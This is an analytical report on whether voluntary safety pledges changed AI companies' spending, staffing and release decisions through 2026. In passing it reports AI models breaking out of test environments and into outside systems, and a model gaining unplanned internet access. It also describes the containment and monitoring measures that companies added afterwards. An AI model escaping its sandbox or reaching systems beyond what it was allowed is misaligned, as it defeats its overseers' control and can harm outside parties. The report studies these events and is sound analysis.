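Companies can also earn points easily. Meta received one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Twelve companies earned the point for advancing safety research, but because the question is yes-or-no, a company that funds a few papers would get the same point as one that employs hundreds of safety researchers.

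The indicator closest to a measure of investment is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To earn the point, a company had to show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it, and the indicator does not measure how much either company spent.

A company's willingness to publish seems to matter at least as much as its resources. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last, and Anthropic scored slightly higher than Google, which is many times its size. Larger companies might still have an advantage because they have more staff to write reports, and Frontier Model Forum members also get shared technical reports on how to carry out their commitments.

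### Whether companies keep the promises that pay

If companies mainly keep promises that also serve their business, the pledges probably added little. The average scores for the eight pledges allow a rough test:

| Pledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
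| Red-teaming (testing a model by trying to misuse or break it) | 35% |
| Helping to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The pledges with the clearest commercial benefit did not score highest. Companies have a strong reason to stop competitors from stealing their model weights, yet that pledge has the lowest average score. They also have an interest in advertising rewards for people who report flaws, since the rewards can only attract reports if people know about them, but eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this.

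The average score for securing model weights is uncertain. The abstract gives 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the detailed scores give 23%, with ten at zero. Palantir, a data-analysis company, accounts for the whole difference. It has full marks in the detailed scores, but the paper's introduction lists it among the companies at zero. Either way, most signatories had published too little about their security to earn any points. They may have good security but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves.

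The scoring is also inconsistent about pledges that don't apply to a company. Many companies got full marks for watermarking because they make no audio or image models. But companies that build few models of their own, and so have few weights to protect, scored zero on security. The four watermarking indicators are worth 13 percentage points of a company's total, so giving these companies full marks for watermarking noticeably raises the overall average.

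Commercial interest is easier to see within the pledge on public reporting. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five published safety evaluations. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, while listing its dangers may not, so companies seem readier to publish evidence when doing so is good for business. An audit of published documents can't show whether they also do more of the work that is profitable.

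In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review instead asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting and rewards for finding flaws. The two audits broadly agree, although both rely on the companies' own accounts.

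### Checks of the Seoul commitments

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, and anyone can check whether it did. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the summit that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a simpler count in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed had published a framework, including ten of the original 16. Six others, including Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, had published no framework, and IBM and Samsung had published documents with a different scope.

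METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, so some of them cannot be credited to the Seoul commitments. But the five new frameworks that Wildeford counted all appeared around the Paris deadline. This timing is the best sign in these audits that a pledge changed what companies did, though all it appears to have changed is whether they published a document.

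In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored how much the 12 frameworks promise, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding and comes from much older industries, so 34% is not necessarily a failure. A framework that combined the best promise any company had made on each criterion would score 54%.

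The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it wrote. Some gaps in the written frameworks still matter a great deal for investment and release decisions. The Seoul promise to hold back models that are too risky means little unless a company defines how much risk is too much, and every company scored below 25% on defining it. Companies often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most frameworks also use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. An outsider can check whether a company published its framework on time, but usually cannot tell whether it has broken its costliest promise, to hold back models that are too risky.

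Stelling and colleagues found another weakness in frameworks that measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models. If every company does this, each can relax its safeguards because the others have, without breaking its own rules. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on more than their pledges. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven reviewers, six of them university researchers and one the head of an advocacy group, gave the companies letter grades on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute gave the reviewers evidence on each company from public sources and a voluntary company survey.

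The table lists the grades from the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, alongside the companies' earlier pledges and the grades from the previous edition. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | White House pledges, 2023 | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
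| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D | D- | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No | Yes |

The four companies that made the White House pledges have the four highest scores. This does not show that the pledges raised the scores, because the White House approached leading American developers, which differ from the other five companies in many other ways. The pattern does not hold for the Seoul commitments, which a wider range of companies signed. Alibaba Cloud did not sign them but scored higher than two signatories, xAI and Mistral, the latter of which came last.

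Four of the eight companies in both editions received a lower grade in 2026, and only Meta improved. Some of the decline could come from changes in the grading, since the reviewers use their own judgement and the list of indicators has grown from the 33 that Stelling and colleagues counted in an earlier edition. But the reviewers are also concerned that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. No company scored above D+ in existential safety, the index's category for keeping control of far more capable AI.

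Disclosure also affects these grades, since ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, more than in any other area. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the winter edition. The prospect of a public grade may have persuaded them to reveal more, which is useful, but a company can answer a survey without changing how it trains a model. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify that any model is safe in use.

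### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a single accord that is known by two names. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, although both companies had made the 2023 pledges.

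According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking other systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
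- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal and external reviewers.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four promises sets a safety budget or a level of risk at which training must stop. They could affect investment only indirectly, for instance if a board delayed a release because of an auditor's report.

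Outsiders could check whether each company has appointed an auditor, whether that auditor is independent, and whether the board committee exists and meets. Checking whether the controls work would be much harder. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so six auditors could apply six different standards. Their reports go to the companies' own boards, and unless a company publishes its report, the public may learn only that an audit took place.

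Little of this had come due by early December 2026. The first deadlines, for appointing auditors and convening board committees, fall at the end of December and the end of January. Future audits can check whether developers met those deadlines, whereas the 2023 pledges mostly contained nothing so definite to check.

Stelling and colleagues' 2025 scores also provide a rough baseline for the accord. Seven of the 12 frameworks they assessed scored zero for internal audit. If all six signatories can show working audit teams in 2027, researchers will have some evidence of change. They will still struggle to attribute it to the accord alone, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments, and Illinois had already passed a law requiring independent audits.

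### Pledges as trials of later laws

A pledge that changes little at first could still be valuable if it lets companies try out a practice that legislators later require. Safety frameworks, for example, began as company policies, and both the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 now call for them. The 2023 White House pledges were meant to last only until regulations covered the same issues, and the 2026 accord says its measures may eventually become law.

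Trials of this kind can show legislators that a rule is practical, because competitors will find it harder to argue that nobody could do what one company already promises. The 54% that Stelling and colleagues calculated for a combined framework comes entirely from promises that at least one developer has made. A law could therefore require three times as much as the median framework does without adding anything new to the industry.

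A written promise is a weak test of a safeguard because it doesn't show what the safeguard costs, how much it delays a release or whether it prevents harm, which are the facts legislators most need. A law that relies on companies' own frameworks can also be as vague as they are. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise that the company "may consider" pausing, for example, is hard to violate.

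The trial of voluntary commitments may also end before laws replace them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the latest index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. Companies that drop a demanding promise could then cite its disappearance as evidence that it was unworkable, though they may have dropped it because of competition.

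The accord's audits could provide a better trial than the frameworks did. The six signatories should have completed about a year of voluntary audits when Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028. If they publish what their auditors examined, how long it took and what it cost, legislators could base an audit law on experience rather than the companies' estimates.

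## Company records of money, computing power and staff devoted to safety

Frontier developers have released few figures on what they devote to safety. Most are percentages of computing power, but each is a share of a different total, so a company that reports 20% may use less computing power for safety than one that reports 6%.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, two weeks before the White House pledges, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. Unlike the White House and Seoul pledges, this promise included a number that someone could in principle check.

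OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after ten months, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% of its computing power it had promised and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Only OpenAI has the usage records that would confirm or refute his account.

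Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, the team would have received less than the 20% figure suggested, because the pledge was for a fixed amount, 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units. The team would have received 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, the team's share would fall from 5% to 1.7%, then 0.6%, then 0.2%. Tripling is realistic, since Anthropic's computing bill tripled in 2025.

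Even if OpenAI gave the team far fewer chips than it had promised, as reported, the team may still have received more than it would have without the pledge.

### OpenAI's figures from 2026

OpenAI published a different kind of 20% figure in a blog post on 18 August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new system for monitoring the company's riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

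The system raises OpenAI's total computing bill by 2% if it covers a tenth of the company's computing, and by 10% if it covers half.

When chips are scarce, the 20% overhead also slows the covered work. A fixed number of chips can do only 83% as much of it (1 divided by 1.2), so the monitoring acts like a tax on the riskiest training. But if OpenAI doubled its risky work, its monitoring costs would also double, and it could report a large increase in safety spending without having become any more careful.

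OpenAI has also reportedly shifted 5–10% of its computing resources from training to safety, and moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. Both figures describe changes, so they are hard to interpret without the starting levels. If safety previously used 5% of all computing power, moving another 5–10% of the total would double or triple its share. If the 5–10% refers only to computing power for training, the increase would be smaller. Some of the shifted computing power may also run the new monitoring system, so adding this figure to the one for monitoring could count the same computing power twice.

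### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closest to directly measuring the share of resources devoted to safety. About 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development went to safety during the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety work included alignment (making a model behave as people intend), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and evaluations.

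Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives a second figure for safety's share of computing power, about 12% of the amount used for AI-driven research. This is a percentage of a smaller total, so it should not be added to the 6%. Anthropic describes both figures as conservative and says some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

One week cannot show a trend, but this week could be a useful baseline. It came after most of Anthropic's temporary security reassignments that spring had ended, and before the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic also wrote that it expects its numbers would shift if developers coordinated on slowing down, which implies that its resource decisions depend partly on what its competitors do.

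Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security from pretraining (the initial stage of training a model) and reinforcement learning (a later stage that works by trial and error). Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

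These moves began in early April, before the summer's accidents, and most had ended by early summer, although the post's date makes them look like a response to the accidents. Because the moves were temporary and any software company would pay for reliability and privacy, counting all 150 engineers as an increase in safety staff would overstate the change.

Anthropic made a larger transfer in November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, and delaying its next training run.

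These transfers affect capability work more directly than hiring would, because they take experienced people away from it. But Anthropic's capability work may not have slowed overall. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. If AI does more of the work, a company can move staff to safety work and still advance faster than before.

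### Safety's share of Anthropic's total investment

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, on 26 October 2026. The filing gave outsiders their first detailed view of the accounts of a company whose main business is building frontier AI. The table combines figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

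| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Computing for training, research and internal use (estimated minimum) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion |

Tom's Hardware estimated research spending by starting with the total computing bill, then subtracting the cost of serving customers and the most that free access to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could have cost. That left at least 66% of the bill. The estimate excludes researchers' pay.

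Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but that figure is a poor measure of its investment. According to Hindustan Times, $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge recorded because notes that investors can exchange for shares rose in value along with the company.

The accounts and the 6% measurement together suggest that safety received roughly $360 million of computing power in the first half of 2026, assuming that the July week was typical and that safety work used chips of average cost. That is 4% of Anthropic's computing bill and about 2% of its revenue. The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic counted conservatively, or lower, because the $5.93 billion includes internal uses of Claude that are not AI research.

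The cost to the company may be several times $360 million. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing power than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If the chips used for safety could have served more customers at the same rate, the company gave up about $2.4 billion in sales. This estimate is probably too high, because the company might have had to cut prices to attract so much extra business, or might have used the chips for training instead.

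Chips seem to limit Anthropic more than cash does. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand. A law that required it to spend an extra $100 million on outside auditors would barely affect its research, but having to reserve a tenth of its research chips for safety would affect it a great deal.

### Reconciling the computing commitments

Press reports give very different totals for the computing power Anthropic has agreed to buy, partly because Anthropic left its own total out of the public prospectus. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites a Wall Street Journal total of $475 billion. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares totals from Reuters and MarketWatch. Tom's Hardware added up the deals itself.

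| Source of the total | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | $475 billion | Agreements over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel |
| Reuters | At least $518 billion | Spending over a decade in a September draft of the prospectus, with about 80% due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Tom's Hardware | $782–807 billion | Every deal with a stated or estimated value, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates |
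| MarketWatch | Up to $807 billion | Potential spending under deals with different terms |

Most of the gap comes from three uncertain items in the highest totals. An estimated $125–150 billion is for Google-designed chips that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Up to $120.5 billion is for a deal with SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, which Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. Another $20 billion or more is for AMD chips, but that deal has no fixed dollar commitment. Without them, the deals Tom's Hardware lists add up to about $517 billion.

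That nearly equals the Reuters total, but partly by coincidence, because Reuters used an earlier document and included some spending that Anthropic could avoid. It is reasonable to infer from all four totals that Anthropic would struggle to avoid $400–500 billion of spending and has plans for about $800 billion.

These contracts limit how much pledges and laws can change total investment in the next few years. A new safety law would not release Anthropic from its minimum payments to Amazon or Google. But the company could use the same chips for safety research, serving customers or training, so a law could still change how it divides them among those uses. If a pledge or law did reduce total investment, the SpaceXAI deal is one place where the effect could appear early. At full delivery, the deal costs about $3.1 billion a month. On the rough estimate above, Anthropic would spend as much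 on it every three or four days as it spent on safety computing in the first half of 2026.

The payments could also create pressure to release models quickly, because they make a long delay much harder to afford. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* says the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to recoup its commitments.

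### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, found no figure for safety spending in the September draft of the filing. Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. It also told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier involves frequent, overlapping releases.

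Anthropic also warned, according to The New Republic, that it might discover dangerous abilities only after releasing a model, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense". Safety spending can therefore protect future revenue, which gives the company a reason to fund some safety work even without a pledge or law.

A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company intends, because companies list many risks to protect themselves from lawsuits and also want to reassure investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He read the filing as ruling out a slowdown unless the rest of the industry joined in. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next training run by at least six weeks.

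No frontier developer appears to report safety spending as a separate audited item. Anthropic spreads safety work across its main cost categories, which are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. OpenAI has filed for a share offering, but the filing is confidential. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, publish audited accounts, but each reports research and development spending for the whole company, a figure that covers far more than AI models.

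Developers have no shared definition of safety work, so an auditor could not just add a line for safety spending to a company's accounts. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes Anthropic's argument to investors that making AI safer requires more powerful AI. A company that took this literally could count a frontier training run as safety spending. An audited figure would need rules for how to count such training, security measures that also protect trade secrets, and researchers who split their time between safety and other work.

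### The share offering and the 15.9% rise

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Investors bought them despite 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing, including the possibility that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. It is unclear from the offering whether Anthropic's safety work attracted buyers, because the fourteenfold rise in revenue reported in the same filing could also explain the demand.

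WPXI reported that the shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay. One day's rise is not enough to show that investors reward caution. If they did, companies would have a commercial reason to make safety pledges and keep them, and the race models would overestimate how much companies lose by slowing down.

Economists test such claims with an event study, which compares a share's movement with the movement they would have expected without the news. Suppose AI shares rose 8% that day, and Anthropic's shares usually moved one and a half times as much as the others. Economists would then have expected Anthropic's shares to rise 12% without the announcement, and would attribute only the remaining 3.9 percentage points to it. If other AI shares fell that day, the announcement's effect could have been larger than 15.9%.

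Researchers usually estimate the normal relationship from 100 or more days of trading. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, and their price had varied widely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at $2 trillion on the first day and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, a fall of roughly a third. A 16% move is much less remarkable for a share this volatile. The public offering also covered only a small part of the company, so a modest amount of buying could have moved the price.

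Even a perfect estimate for the day would include the effects of more than the training delay. In the same essay, Amodei announced the staff transfers, a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses newly trained models for AI research. He also called for laws that would bind Anthropic's competitors. Investors may have liked some of these announcements and disliked others.

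The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. A 15.9% rise on a value of about $1.3 trillion is roughly $200 billion, more than ten times Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue. A six-week delay could hardly be worth that much by itself. If the essay did cause the rise, investors probably changed their minds about something larger, such as the chance of a disaster, the prospect of rivals slowing down too, or how far ahead Anthropic's unreleased models were.

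Minute-by-minute prices would help show whether the essay caused the rise, since a rise that began before Amodei published it could not be a reaction to it unless the news had leaked. Repeated announcements would help more, because if several developers' shares rose after safety delays on days when the rest of the market was calm, the pattern would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

Ordinary shareholders would have little power to stop a delay they disliked. Under the structure in the prospectus, a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. A falling share price could still make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares.

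### Pledges, accidents and laws as causes

OpenAI made the Superalignment pledge before there was any binding law on frontier models, and the pledge set out a specific transfer of resources. It is therefore the clearest case of a pledge that should have changed investment, but OpenAI reportedly failed to keep it. The later changes have several possible causes.

| Change | Began | Events shortly before | Explanation given |
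|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers | April 2026 | A much more capable model, Mythos; California's law in force since January | Exposure to attack was growing faster than defences |
| OpenAI adds costly monitoring | August 2026 | Hugging Face breach; strong test results for Astra, a new model; EU enforcement powers | The breach and Astra's abilities |
| Anthropic tightens monitoring of tests | August 2026 | Its models' break-ins; EU enforcement powers | The break-ins |
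| Anthropic moves more than 100 other staff | November 2026 | White House accord; elections; share offering | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

Accidents are the best-supported explanation for the August changes. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, the kind of failure it had just disclosed. The cause of OpenAI's monitoring is less clear. Constantin traces the company's August slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and to tests on 7 August, after which OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework. That framework is a voluntary commitment, so it may have shaped OpenAI's response to both events.

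The April transfers show that a developer can move staff before any public accident. Anthropic said its security team had seen that Mythos would be a target for well-resourced attackers. Theft of Mythos would also hurt Anthropic's business, so the company might have moved the staff even without a safety framework or California's law.

The November transfers are the hardest to explain. Amodei denied that an incident had prompted them, but they came after incidents at several companies that summer, listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. They also followed the White House accord and an election that probably raised the threat of regulation, and Amodei called for legislation in his essay.

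In these statements, no company attributes its decisions to a law. This is weak evidence that laws had no effect, because companies have a reason to present their decisions as voluntary if they want to look responsible or persuade legislators that rules are unnecessary. Companies can more easily admit that an accident influenced them if it is already public. Dated internal budgets could help distinguish between these explanations, for instance by showing whether Anthropic had planned the November transfers before the accord or the elections.

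A law's effect should also appear at several companies around the same time, including those that had no accident. Outsiders can't check for this until more companies publish regular figures. If Anthropic repeats its one-week measurement in 2027, after the New York and Illinois laws take effect, a rise from 6% could still be due to the staff it moved in November rather than the laws.

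## Case histories of training pauses and release decisions

Pausing a training run or holding back a finished model is more likely to lose a company money than moving chips and staff to safety work, which it can do without delaying any product. Pauses and withheld releases are therefore a tougher test of whether safety frameworks constrain the companies that write them. Nearly all the known cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies had loosened their written commitments before their longest delays.

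### Promises the companies loosened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time it built a model that reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force did not fully define the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the policy contained thresholds for the fourth level. According to Obsolete, the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic originally promised were still missing.

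Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, removed a more important commitment: Anthropic's promise to delay developing or releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic will hold back such a model only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, an anonymous site's summary of reporting by Axios.

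Anthropic's promise to hold back depends on its having a significant lead, which may rarely happen. Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, the promise covers almost no situation that Anthropic expects to face. Outsiders can't tell whether it counts, because that depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased models.

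Since April 2025, a clause in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This clause is easier to check than Anthropic's because the other developer's release is public and OpenAI has to announce any adjustment.

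The case for both exceptions is that if one developer pauses alone, the most powerful models could end up with whoever is least careful. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the related argument that a leading company can lead the rest of the industry to adopt better practices, and that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends revising frameworks more generally. He compares them to early versions of a product, which a company releases, tries out and improves. Nobody knew in 2023 how to manage risks from models that didn't exist yet, and mature research could have taken decades. He suggests critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

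By that standard, the revisions are mixed. Redefining a safety level after trying to use it is the kind of learning Karnofsky describes. Making a pause depend on a lead over competitors is a response to competition, and it does not help answer the original question of which safeguards are good enough.

Critics also object that Anthropic itself decides whether to proceed. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* compares the company to a pilot with an unresolved fault on the checklist who is under pressure to take off because a rival just has. The pilot may be entirely sincere, but nobody outside the cockpit can stop the flight. The same criticism applies to the 2023 version, since Anthropic could always have rewritten it. By dropping the promise publicly, Anthropic at least let people know what to expect.

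### A delay of less than a week

The most direct case of a framework delaying a release dates from February 2025. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. If the model had reached the third safety level, the policy would have required stronger protections, and without them Anthropic would have had to weaken the model or postpone it.

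Amodei ordered more tests, although competitors were preparing their own releases and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful.

The promise, the warning and the delay are consistent here, which is good evidence that the policy affected a decision under pressure. But the delay was very short, and the tests gave the result the company needed. Three months later, when Claude Opus 4 did warrant third-level protections, Anthropic added them and released the model. The policy had required extra safeguards, which cost money, but had not kept a model off the market for long.

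### The restraint of 2026

In 2026 both companies held back more often and for longer.

| Decision | Began or announced | Length | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos to selected organisations | April | No fixed end | Newer models have followed, including Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | Over |
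| OpenAI holds its largest planned training run | Announced 18 August | Until 28 August | Over |
| Anthropic pauses some training of unreleased models | Announced 31 August | Several weeks | Over |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra in stages | 3 September | Days for most paying users, longer for full cyber abilities | GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | About 20 September | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
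| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | November | At least six weeks | In force until January or later |
| Anthropic stops general release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | No fixed end | In force |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's August pause followed both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's early cyber test results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during development, as well as before release, if a model reaches the Critical level for cyber risk. OpenAI therefore had a written reason to slow down, but the breach had also just shown that its test environments were not secure, and it might have paused for that reason alone.

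According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI spent two weeks strengthening its research environments and testing them against attack. It then resumed smaller training runs but kept the largest one on hold. According to OpenAI's later account of the Astra launch, that run restarted on 28 August. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Customers would have noticed little, since OpenAI began releasing Astra 16 days after it announced the pause, though it might have released the model sooner without the pause.

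Anthropic's summer pause also followed accidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after the break-ins it had disclosed in late July.

The September pause was shorter than the August one but broader. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October. As a condition for resuming, OpenAI cut off internet access during frontier training until it had better safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI,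 blocks internet access over security risks*.

OpenAI decided for itself when its fixes were good enough. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, so until then outsiders could have believed that training was still on hold. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

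The two training pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and neither stopped all training. Their cost also depends on what else OpenAI could do with its chips. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra had left the company so short of computing power by 11 September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company turning customers away loses less from a training pause, because it can use some of the idle chips to serve them. A pause at such a time is therefore weaker evidence of willingness to lose money than the same pause with chips to spare. However, there is no sign that OpenAI paused to free up chips for customers, and it used a great deal of computing power on security tests during the September pause.

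### Limited and cancelled releases

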